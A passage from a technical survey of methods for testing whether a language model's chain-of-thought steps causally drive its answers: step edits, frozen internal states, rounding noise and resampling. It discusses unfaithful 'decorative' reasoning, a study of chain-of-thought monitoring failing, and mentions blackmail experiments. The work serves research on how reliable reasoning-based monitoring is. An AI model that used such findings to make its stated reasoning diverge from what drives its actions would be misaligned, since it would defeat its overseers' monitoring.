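| Change every copy | 12 x 3 = 38. 38 + 5 = 43. | The lines agree | Conflict with the question; the edit covers several steps |
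| Perturb the surrounding steps, to test the second line | 12 x 3 = 38. 36 + 5 = 41. | Less support from other steps | A contradiction, now introduced on purpose |

The simplest remedy is to delete the frozen text that follows the edit. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the change in the model's margin, meaning its preference for the correct answer over the best alternative. On GSM8K, the margin fell by about 96% for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and by 61.5% for Gemma-2-9B. On a logic task that Gemma solved 99% of the time, corrupting the reasoning increased its margin by 52.5%.

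The drop in performance should be measured against a baseline cut at the same point. If a researcher compares a trace that ends at "12 x 3 = 38" with the complete original trace, the drop includes the effect of losing "36 + 5 = 41", which would lower performance even if the first line were correct. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small drop is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the model relies little on the corrupted step or that the steps before it were already enough.

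After a cut, the researcher can ask for an answer immediately or let the model continue. An immediate answer requires the model to do the remaining work without writing it down. If the model continues, the test measures the edit's total effect, and the model may write the original value again in the new text.

Changing every copy avoids the conflict between lines, but replacing 36 with 38 everywhere would produce a new error, "38 + 5 = 41", so the researcher has to change the sum as well. With both lines edited, the experiment measures the effect of the value wherever it appears and can no longer isolate the effect of the first line.

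There is some evidence that models react differently to an error when the rest of the text is consistent with it. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested models as judges that approve or reject finished solutions. They made two wrong versions of each of 720 correct solutions, one with the wrong value only in the final answer and one with it everywhere the answer appeared. DeepSeek V4-Flash approved 18% of the first version and 25% of the second, and Qwen3.6 approved 34% and 54%. A third, smaller judge approved fewer of the consistent versions, 62% compared with 71%.

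The same experiment shows that a single edit can easily go unnoticed. Changing one number in the middle of a solution while keeping the final answer correct made no measurable difference to any judge's approval rate. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used each altered number. A judge reading a solution may also behave differently from a model finishing its own solution.

### A text edit and an internal edit of the same step

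An answer can change because the model followed the edit or because the edit confused it. These causes are easier to tell apart when the edit implies one particular new answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) built puzzles with this property for *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*. Each prompt lists invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model follows a chain of two to six of them, writing down the result of each step. For every step, they chose an alternative result that leads to a known different answer through other facts in the prompt.

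In the text test, they replaced the result, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In the internal test, they ran the model on a prompt in which one fact led to the alternative result, recorded the network's activations where the model wrote that result, and copied them into the original run at the same step without editing its text.

For Qwen3-4B, the text edit produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases, and the internal edit did so in 76.9% of 851. Among steps where both edits applied, 111 produced the predicted answer only under the text edit and 14 only under the internal edit. The gap between the two success rates was 20.2 points on two-step puzzles and 6.6 points on six-step puzzles. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model's answer depends on its stated steps, possibly because the model rereads text that the edit has made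 inconsistent.

In a control experiment, copying activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model needs to solve the puzzle, produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. The internal method therefore seems to miss some real influence, which may account for part of the 11-point gap. Copying activations at random positions produced the predicted answer in about 9% to 12.5% of cases, so both tests detected a specific effect of the step.

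The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 67.6% on the text test and 54.8% on the internal test. Its score on the internal test fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step puzzles, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. The puzzles involve looking up facts, and the results may not carry over to mathematics or programming.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A step is necessary if the model cannot reach the answer without it, even when every other step is in place. It is sufficient if the model can reach the answer from it when the other steps give little support. A single edit in an otherwise intact trace tests only necessity.

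Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure both. Let $y^*$ be the answer the model gives after its full original trace. They cut the trace after the step they are testing, prompt for an immediate answer, and record the probability of $y^*$ with the earlier steps intact or altered:

$$N = P(y^* \mid \text{context intact, step intact}) - P(y^* \mid \text{context intact, step altered})$$

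$$S = P(y^* \mid \text{context altered, step intact}) - P(y^* \mid \text{context altered, step altered})$$

Their True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects, $\tfrac{1}{2}(|N| + |S|)$. To alter a step, they shift each of its numbers by one to three. If the tested step contains no numbers, they delete it.

Suppose the arithmetic trace continues with "Check: 12 + 12 + 12 + 5 = 41", and the answer 41 has the following invented probabilities. With the earlier lines intact, the probability is 0.99 after the correct check and 0.97 after an altered one, so $N$ is 0.02. With the earlier lines altered, it is 0.70 after the correct check and 0.10 after an altered one, so $S$ is 0.60. The check's score is therefore 0.31. The check is almost unnecessary in the original trace, but it can make the correct answer much more likely when the earlier lines are wrong.

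On MATH, a set of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B had a score of at most 0.005, as did about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B. They call such steps decorative, meaning that they look useful but contribute almost nothing to the answer. They included both calculations and checks. In one trigonometry problem, garbling a check changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

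The method handles copies better than a plain frozen edit does. Cutting the trace removes later copies, and altering the earlier steps weakens most earlier copies. But the random shifts also create contradictions among the earlier steps, so $S$ still depends partly on how the model resolves them.

Requiring an immediate answer can also hide a step's importance. Early in a long solution, the model may give the right answer almost no probability whatever the step contains. Both effects are then near zero even if the rest of the solution depends on that step. Later steps scored higher on average, which could be for this reason or because the model makes more use of them.

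Nikankin and colleagues found that single steps rarely matter even without a contradiction. They left the rest of the trace intact and changed one step in four ways:

- deleting it
- replacing it with "Let me think..." and dots, at the same length
- rewording it with another model
- replacing its activations with an average taken from the same sentence placed in ten other traces

These interventions rarely had a meaningful effect on how often the model answered correctly. None of them introduces a false value, so a tendency to reject false statements can't explain the result. Nikankin and colleagues attribute it to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

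They then removed many steps together. They started with the shortest opening part of a trace that was enough for a correct answer, and deleted sentences as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the text remained reasonably probable for that model. The remaining text contained 18% to 31% of the sentences in the opening part, depending on the model and benchmark. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, about 14 sentences remained, compared with an average of 97 in a full trace.

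Removing any sentence from this core would break one of the two conditions, yet the model could usually do without any one sentence of the full trace. Whether a step is necessary therefore depends on which other steps are present.

### Does an unchanged answer make a step decorative?

The best evidence that some steps are decorative comes from deleting many at once. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps of Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions by score, deleted some, and had the model answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half, but accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. Copies within the lowest-scoring half cannot explain the preserved accuracy, because they were deleted too, so whatever the model needed must have been in the remaining half or in the question.

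They also took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to altered steps that a 7-billion-parameter model had ignored. On one set of competition problems, this turned 55% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones at the most responsive layer, against 4% for a random change of the same size. So the score reflects something about how the model processes a step. The result does not explain why the model ignored the altered steps, which might have been because an intact copy was available.

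*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) states the redundancy objection plainly: a model that reasons by several routes will look as if its steps are decorative, because removing a step from one route leaves the others. The effect shrinks quickly as routes are added. Suppose a trace contains $k$ independent routes, each succeeds with probability $p$, and the model answers correctly if at least one succeeds. Disabling one route then lowers accuracy by

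$$p(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the loss is 90 percentage points for one route, 9 for two, 0.9 for three, and 0.09 for four. Few experiments could detect a loss of 0.09 points.

The sufficiency measure partly addresses this objection. A step that contains a whole route, like the check in the arithmetic trace, will score well once the other routes are altered. But most steps are only one link in a route. Altering all the earlier steps also breaks the links that such a step depends on, so it can score near zero on sufficiency even though the model used it. It can also score near zero on necessity, because the other routes still lead to the answer without it.

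A step may also have influenced later steps before the test begins. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) distinguishes whether a step was useless when the model wrote it from whether the model still needs it to reach the answer. If a researcher deletes "12 x 3 = 36" and keeps "36 + 5 = 41", the model will probably answer 41, so it no longer needs the first line. But without that line, it might never have written the second. Deleting low-scoring steps from a finished trace has the same limitation, because the content of the remaining steps may have come from the deleted ones.

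Garcia's results suggest that the two questions can have different answers. When models read finished solutions, their answers mostly followed the answer stated in the solution. But when Garcia probed models as they wrote, the models had settled on their final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases.

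## Freezing the words and freezing the model's internal state

Suppose a researcher changes the first 36 to 38 and keeps the second equation, "36 + 5 = 41", word for word. The network still recomputes the keys and values for that equation with the 38 in context.

The 38 can therefore affect the answer in two ways, even though no later word has changed. The network can attend to the 38 itself when it produces the answer, or it can attend to the second equation, whose state now depends on the 38. To block the second route, the researcher has to freeze the internal state as well as the words.

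### How unchanged words can carry an edit

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, measured how much of an edit's effect passes through the states of unchanged words. Each prompt contained a rule, such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", and a field giving the order's status, with more text after it. Changing the status from pending to shipped reverses the correct decision. Li stored the state for the old prompt, replaced parts of it with the state for the new one, and scored the result from 0 (the old prompt's decision) to 1 (the new prompt's decision).

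For Llama-3.1-8B, replacing only the state of the status field scored -0.03, so the model decided as if nothing had changed. Recomputing the state of the later text scored 1.0, although its words were identical in both prompts. The model had evidently made the decision while processing the text after the field, and its answer depended on the result stored there. In the three models Li examined most closely, a few tokens, typically punctuation and line breaks, held much of that result. Replacing the states of the eight most influential later tokens scored 0.74 to 0.79, while replacing eight random ones scored at most 0.035.

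The later states might have contained only copies of the status. To test this, Li kept the status the same and changed one token of the rule so that the correct decision reversed. Copying the later states into the old run reversed the decision completely, but copying the state of the changed rule token had no effect. The later states therefore held the decision, not just the status.

Li puts the field's own contribution at less than 1% of the decision, but it was about 14% for Mistral-7B, and 55% for Llama-3.1-70B in a test where the field was part of a stored user profile. The share also depends on whether the model reasons first. When Qwen3-8B answered immediately, its decision did not follow a new status if the later states were old. When it wrote out its reasoning first, its decision followed the new status every time, which Li attributes to the model reading the field again as it wrote.

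The internal state can carry an influence even when nobody edits the text. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30, and it answered 17. They then raised the activation of one neuron at the last position before the answer, and stopped intervening before the network processed the first digit. The model again wrote 1, but followed it with 5. The text was the same in both runs up to the second digit, so only the stored state could have carried the difference. Replacing the output of one attention head while the network processed the 1 restored the answer to 17. Huang and Liu selected this case because the answer switched. On a new prompt, the same intervention shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed at 17.

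### Which routes each procedure leaves open

Let $m$ be the frozen words, and let $H_1$ and $H_0$ be their internal states when the network processes them after the edited and the original token. $Y_{x,m,h}$ is the outcome with version $x$ of the token, words $m$ and state $h$. Freezing only the words measures

$$E[Y_{1,m,H_1}] - E[Y_{0,m,H_0}]$$

and freezing the state as well measures

$$E[Y_{1,m,H_0}] - E[Y_{0,m,H_0}]$$

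Both are controlled direct effects, but the second holds more of the model fixed. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives the part of the first effect that passes through the recomputed states, $E[Y_{1,m,H_1}] - E[Y_{1,m,H_0}]$.

In the earlier invented example, the edit raised the chance of a wrong answer from 0.02 to 0.10 with the original second equation frozen. Suppose it raises the chance only to 0.05 when the researcher also keeps the equation's old state. Then 0.03 of the effect comes from attending to the 38 directly, and 0.05 comes through the recomputed state of the equation.

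A researcher can also block attention by setting to zero the weight that one position gives to another. Blocking attention from the answer to the 38 removes the edit's direct effect on the answer, but the edit can still affect the answer through the second equation.

| Procedure | Directly from the edit to the answer | Through the states of unchanged words | Through changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
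| Regenerate the later text | Open | Open | Open |
| Same words, recomputed state | Open | Open | Closed |
| Same words, stored state | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Same words, recomputed state, answer cannot attend to the edit | Closed | Open | Closed |

Blocking attention to a piece of text can easily make a model seem less dependent on that text than it is, because the indirect route through other tokens stays open. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2% when the question came last. Other tokens had already attended to the question, and the answer position could still attend to them. The drop therefore measures only what direct attention to the question adds to this indirect access, which is less than the model's total dependence on the question.

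Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, want a model's answer to depend on its reasoning trace, so they block attention from the answer to the instruction. They deliberately keep the trace's internal states, which the network computed with the instruction present, so the instruction can still affect the answer indirectly. Deleting the instruction and having the network process the trace alone is simpler, but it replaces those states, and it gave lower accuracy and faithfulness than blocking. Wang and colleagues count any influence of the instruction through the trace's states as influence through the reasoning. A test that changes the instruction and freezes only the trace's words would count the same influence as direct, so results from the two approaches aren't interchangeable.

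The choice of positions to block also matters. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to one sentence from every later token and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. They describe the result as a direct effect between two sentences. But blocking also changes the model's internal states at the sentences in between, and those states can pass the change on. The effect is therefore direct only in the sense that no words change. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first token at sensitive positions, other positions could still pass on its influence.

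Blocking attention and reusing old states both put the network in a condition that never occurs in ordinary generation, and that condition may itself affect the output. Bogdan and colleagues so compared their results with those from resampling, which avoids this problem. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling measures a total effect and is itself noisy.

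### Freezing the state step by step

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues froze both the words and the internal state of a reasoning trace and edited the prompt. Qwen3-8B read a description of a patient and chose among ten thyroid diagnoses. The researchers added or removed one sentence of the description, which stated either the patient's sex or whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone.

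The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a trace from the prompt without the detail, and choose a point in it at which to ask for the answer.
2. Process that prompt, the trace up to the chosen point, and the cue "The final answer is:". Store the keys and values at every layer for every token except the last one of the cue.
3. Process the prompt with the detail included, and keep the keys and values of the prompt tokens.
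4. Join the prompt states from step 3 to the trace and cue states from step 2.
5. Process the last token of the cue with this combined state, and read off the probability of the correct diagnosis.

The direct effect is this probability minus the probability from the prompt without the detail.

An immediate answer is uninformative near the start of a trace, where the model can't yet reach the diagnosis, and near the end, where the trace often states it. So Bürger and colleagues asked the model for an immediate answer at 20 evenly spaced points and used the earliest point after which its most probable answer no longer changed.

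Joining the two sets of states requires matching their positions. The added sentence makes the prompt longer, so the trace would normally start at a later position, but its stored keys contain the old positions. In Qwen3-8B, position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens, so adding the same number to every position in a sequence changes nothing. Bürger and colleagues therefore shift the longer prompt's positions so that both prompts end at the same position and every token of the trace keeps its original one. For example, if the prompt has 300 tokens without the added sentence and 308 with it, they number the longer one from -7 to 300.

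The network has to reprocess at least one token after the prompt, because otherwise none of those tokens would have attended to the new detail and the prediction could not change. If it reprocessed several, the earlier ones could pass information about the detail to the later ones, which the stored states are meant to prevent. Reprocessing only the last token gives the network a single pass in which to use the detail.

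When Bürger and colleagues froze only the words, the average direct effect was about 8% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 22% for the thyroxine query. With the state frozen, the figures were about 7% and 14%. Freezing the state therefore made almost no difference for sex but removed more than a third of the remaining effect of the thyroxine query. For both details, freezing the words alone removed most of the total effect.

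These averages cover 1,000 traces per patient, with 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query, all with the same diagnosis. The comparison with the total effect is also imperfect, since the total effect is measured on answers after complete traces and the direct effect on an immediate answer partway through. Even so, the results differ greatly from Li's, where nearly all of the effect passed through the states of unchanged words in most tests without reasoning. A researcher who freezes only the words can't assume that this route is negligible or that it dominates.

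### Rounding differences

As a further precaution, Bürger and colleagues processed the new prompt together with the full trace in step 3, although they needed only the prompt's states. In principle, those states don't depend on what follows, but the hardware used different programs for short and long sequences, and the resulting rounding differences shifted measured probabilities by up to about 0.1. If the total effect is 0.2, a direct effect that is 7% of it is only 0.014, so rounding could easily hide it.

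Because computers round numbers, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example that, on a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) - 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ - 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Kernels, the programs that do a network's arithmetic, add numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are processing together. The order can also depend on how many tokens of a sequence they process at once, so a model that writes a trace token by token can end up with slightly different states from one that reads the same trace in a single pass.

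These differences can change the text. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times with greedy decoding, which should always give the same output, and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests or tokens they process together, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

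### Resuming, repeating and re-feeding

To measure the effect of a single token, researchers usually cut a finished response short, insert a different token, and submit the text as a new prompt. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested whether this gives the same results as continuing from the internal state the model had when it wrote the response.

Three models solved GSM8K problems: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning, and Phi-4-mini. Each wrote eight solutions per problem. Matteson then selected up to five tokens per solution where the model had nearly chosen a different one, meaning the most probable token was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. Each selected token also had to come just after a boundary between the 16-token blocks in which the software stores the model's state, so that the software could resume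 from there.

For each selected token, the credit estimate compares the original token $a$ with its most probable alternative $a'$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x_{<t}, a, c_k) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x_{<t}, a', c'_k)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before the token, $c_k$ and $c'_k$ are sampled continuations, and $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If three of four continuations are correct after the original token and one of four after the alternative, the credit is 0.5.

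Matteson computed every estimate in three passes:

- Resume: the software continued from the keys and values it had stored while the model wrote the solution.
- Repeat: it ran the same batch of requests again, still from the stored state.
- Re-feed: it cleared the stored state and recomputed everything from the text.

All three passes used the same random numbers, so with exact arithmetic their estimates would have been identical. Matteson counted an estimate as changed if its sign (positive, negative or zero) differed from the first pass, and excluded tokens for which all three passes gave zero. The last two columns of the table concern the selection of critical tokens.

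| Setting | Changed by re-feeding | Changed by repeating | Overlap after re-feeding | Overlap after repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one greedy continuation | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Reinforcement-trained Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
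| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 4, batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ordinary kernels, re-feeding changed the estimates 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating did. But repeating alone changed 9% to 23% of them, so resuming from the stored state doesn't make individual estimates reproducible either.

The counting rule inflates the gap somewhat. A token with a nonzero estimate only in the re-feed pass is included and automatically counted as changed. In the main experiment this happened for 77 of 636 tokens, while only 18 were nonzero in the repeat alone. When Matteson counted only tokens with a nonzero estimate in the first pass, the gap fell but was still substantial, at between 7 and 21 points.

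The last row of the table is the best evidence that rounding caused the disagreement. It covers only ten problems and 106 counted tokens, but all three passes gave identical results. Changing kernels would not have fixed an error in how Matteson restored the text or drew the continuations.

Matteson ran re-feeding only once per setting, so the experiment can't show how closely repeated runs agree. Re-feeding also changes how the software groups its work, which may contribute to the gap along with the recomputed prefix. The percentages come from near-ties, where a small numerical difference can most easily change the next token, and cover only one set of problems and one type of hardware. Matteson also develops a tool for saving model states, but the paper's first recommendation is batch-invariant kernels, which don't require it.

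### Why averages survive and selections suffer

A rounding difference changes each token's probability slightly, and the sampler usually still picks the same token. Occasionally, the boundary between two tokens shifts past the random number used for sampling, so the sampler picks a different token and the rest of the continuation can differ too. The new continuation still comes from almost the same distribution, so on average it is about as likely to be correct as the old one.

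This is why averages over many tokens are largely unaffected. In Matteson's main experiment, re-feeding shifted the average credit by -0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.029 to 0.006. Most changed estimates had moved to or from zero. With four continuations on each side, a single answer turning from right to wrong can move an estimate from 0 to 0.25 or -0.25. At most 6.2% of the estimates changed sign after re-feeding, and at most 5.9% after repeating.

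Selection is more fragile because it turns each estimate into a yes or no. Following a common way of finding critical tokens, Matteson selected those with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. Suppose one changed continuation lowers a token's credit from 0.5 to 0.25, and another raises a different token's credit from 0.25 to 0.5. The average stays the same, but the first token drops out of the selection and the second enters it.

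The overlaps in the table are the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Repeating gave overlaps of 0.63 to 0.96 with the original selection, which is the best that re-feeding could be expected to achieve. Re-feeding gave 0.34 to 0.90. In every disagreement, at least one of the two estimates was within $1/K$ of the threshold, and a single continuation can move an estimate by that much. The overlap was highest with 16 continuations, where $1/K$ is smallest. With so few continuations, the sampling error is large, so a researcher who drew new random numbers would get a different selection even with identical arithmetic.

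### Telling rounding noise from a causal path

Bürger and colleagues compared stored states with recomputed ones, as did Matteson, but for different parts of the text. Matteson recomputed the text before the changed token. A token's state depends only on the tokens up to and including it, so the change cannot affect the states there, and any difference is numerical noise. If a researcher changes an earlier 36 to 38 and recomputes the unchanged equation "36 + 5 = 41", the equation's state would differ even with exact arithmetic. That difference is part of the edit's effect, so removing it as noise would be a mistake.

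A simple control is to run the unedited text first with the stored state and then with the recomputed state. The words are the same, so any difference in the outcome is noise added by the procedure. Repeating the same computation is a weaker check, because kernels usually give the same rounding error under the same conditions. A difference in rounding error between a short sequence and a long one could therefore look like a stable effect, which is why Bürger and colleagues used sequences of equal length.

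Batch-invariant kernels remove the noise and leave the causal path intact. The two main open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, both offer them. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its feature as a beta version, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents SGLang's deterministic mode. These kernels are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports a measurement in which a single request that needed deterministic output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. The slowdown is a serious problem for a commercial service, but less so for an experiment. Matteson recommends resuming from the stored state where such kernels aren't available, and reporting a repeat in every case. The repeat takes one extra batch of requests, and Matteson's experiments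 cost less than $10 in total.

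## Estimating a step's effect by sampling many continuations

Averaging over many continuations separates the effect of an edit from the luck of the sampler, and drawing the replacement text from the model itself removes the need for a handwritten edit. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. The procedure, known as resampling, has four steps:

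1. Fix a prefix, usually the opening part of a response the model has already written.
2. Choose alternatives for the next token or sentence from those the model might produce there.
3. Sample many continuations after each alternative, up to the final answer.
4. Compare how often each answer occurs.

Bigelow and colleagues did this at every token of a response, for every alternative above a minimum probability. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers when token $w$ appears at position $t$, the distribution for the position as a whole is

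$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

They tested GPT-3.5 and found that $o_t$ was often stable for long stretches and then changed abruptly. For one trivia question, the most common answer until token 34 was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney. After that token, nearly all continuations ended with the answer Mia Sara.

In the arithmetic trace, a researcher would fix the prefix "12 x 3 =" and sample 100 continuations after 36 and 100 after 38. With the invented error rates used earlier, about 2 of the first group and 70 of the second would end in a wrong answer. The difference of 68 percentage points estimates the total effect, whose true value is 67.5 points.

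### Why this is a randomized experiment

In a clinical trial, a coin toss decides who receives the treatment, so the two groups do not differ systematically in anything else. The sampler's random number serves the same purpose when continuations are sampled from a fixed prefix. Both groups of continuations start from the same text, so the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the reasoning so far are identical.

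He, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove this for coding agents in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, where they call it "sequential randomization by construction". Let $\tau$ be the prefix, $A$ the next action and $Y$ the outcome. For any action $a$ that has some probability of occurring after $\tau$,

$$E[Y \mid \tau, do(A = a)] = E[Y \mid \tau, A = a]$$

As with the 38 in the arithmetic trace, it makes no difference whether the sampler picks $a$ or a researcher inserts it.

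The proof rests on three assumptions. The recorded prefix has to determine everything the model sees, which fails if the agent's software drops or summarizes old text without recording it. The sampler's randomness has to be independent of the task and of later randomness. For agents, the environment has to respond the same way when an action is repeated. He and colleagues repeated 100 actions three times each and always got the same response, and none of their runs dropped any context. They treat the sampler's independence as a modeling assumption because traces alone can't confirm it.

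### What a single prefix leaves out

The estimate applies only to the prefix tested. A wrong product may make a correct final answer much less likely after "12 x 3 =" but have almost no effect in a trace that has already stated the total twice. To estimate an average effect, a researcher has to sample prefixes as well as continuations.

Macar and colleagues estimated how sentences in Qwen3-8B's reasoning affected its decisions about whether to interview a job candidate. For each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, they generated 500 traces and sampled only one new continuation from every sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions. For one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate by 7.5 points. For another, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered it by 5.9 points.

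The same experiment shows that a sentence can strongly predict the outcome without much affecting it. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Such a small effect is hard to interpret when the model would almost always write the same sentence, because resampling then produces few alternatives to compare it with.

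Some alternatives never appear, however many continuations are sampled. In their blackmail experiments, Macar and colleagues sampled with a top-p value of 0.95, which means that at each step the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough to cover 95% of the probability. After "12 x 3 =", the token 36 has a probability of 0.97, so under that setting it would be the only token kept, and sampling would not reveal the effect of 38. A researcher could insert 38 by hand, but would then be measuring the effect of a token that the model never writes with that setting.

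He and colleagues check for this at every point they study. They sample the next action several times, and if the agent always chooses the same action, they substitute a different one. They execute the substitute in the real environment, since making up the environment's response would add a second intervention.

Later prefixes of a trace leave less work to do, so more continuations finish within a fixed token limit. Continuations often start to succeed from a certain point onward, and this can look like a breakthrough in the reasoning when it may only mean that less work remained. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, therefore compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Among 178 combinations of a math problem and a small model, only one met Bulut's criteria for a prefix that gave the model something a restart could not. The prefixes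 still helped, mostly by saving tokens. In the nine long traces where Bulut could match the budgets exactly, continuing beat restarting every time, by a median of 31 points.

### How many continuations are enough

If a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ continuations succeeds in one group and a share $p_0$ of $n_0$ in the other, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

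With 100 continuations in each group and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 0.071, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points in each direction. For the arithmetic trace, with error rates of 2% and 70%, the standard error is 0.048, which is small enough to detect the 68-point difference easily. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% probability when success rates are near 50% would take about 1,600 continuations per group.

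Many experiments sample only a few continuations per prefix. Bulut began with four and counted three or more successes as a sign that the model could solve the problem from there. A prefix with a true success rate of 50% would meet that threshold 31% of the time, so Bulut extended ambiguous cases to eight continuations.

He et al. sampled eight continuations per prefix to measure the effects of 190 steps taken by coding agents. Only 5.3% of the effects were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They conclude that uncertainty about the outcome comes mainly from the task and that individual steps contribute little. But with eight continuations per group, the estimated effect on a yes-or-no outcome near 50% has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Their outcome, the share of relevant files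 the agent found, varied less than a yes-or-no outcome would, and in half of the cases it was identical in all eight runs, but an experiment of this size still can't rule out moderate effects.

Sampling noise can also make a model look more sensitive to single tokens than it is. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions. With 20 continuations per alternative token, the share of continuations giving each answer to one question fluctuated from token to token. With 1,000, most of the fluctuations vanished, leaving only a few abrupt changes. The differences between independent estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations, as expected if the variation were pure sampling noise.

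Between abrupt changes, neighboring positions have nearly the same answer distribution, so Bigelow and colleagues pool their samples to reduce the number needed. With 30 continuations per alternative, pooling improved the estimates about as much as tripling the number of samples. Pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw data at the largest changes, which are often what a researcher wants to find. The method's 90% intervals also contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it.

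### Comparing the best and worst token

Picking the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates biases the gap between them upward. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, 2026) took one position in each of 500 math traces by Qwen3-1.7B and compared every token with a probability of at least 1%, using 128 continuations per token. They chose problems that the model had solved in two to six of eight attempts, and almost all the positions were among the 5% where the next token was most uncertain. The gap in success rate between the best and worst tokens averaged 7.3 percentage points and was above 14.1 in a tenth of the cases.

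These gaps overstate the real differences, because each is the highest of several noisy estimates minus the lowest. At a true success rate of 50%, an estimate from 128 continuations has a standard error of 4.4 points. Five tokens with the same success rate would show an average gap of about 10 points at that rate, or about 6 points at a true rate of 90%. Positions had 5.4 tokens on average, so noise alone could produce gaps of roughly the observed size.

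Some of the differences are probably real. Yang and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the network's activations at each candidate token and tested it on other problems. The best version scored 58.7% at ranking pairs of tokens, where chance is 50%, and shuffling the training labels reduced the score to chance. The model's own probabilities scored only 50.9%, so the token it preferred at these positions was hardly more likely than the alternative to lead to a correct answer. Letting a predictor choose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions per trace raised accuracy on 100 held-out problems from 50.2% to 54.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.6 to 8.3 points.

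### Measuring the importance of a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues extended resampling from tokens to sentences. Let $S_i$ be the original sentence at position $i$, and $T_i$ a sentence that the model writes in its place when it continues from the same prefix. $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the original sentence stays, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer after a replacement. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

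$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

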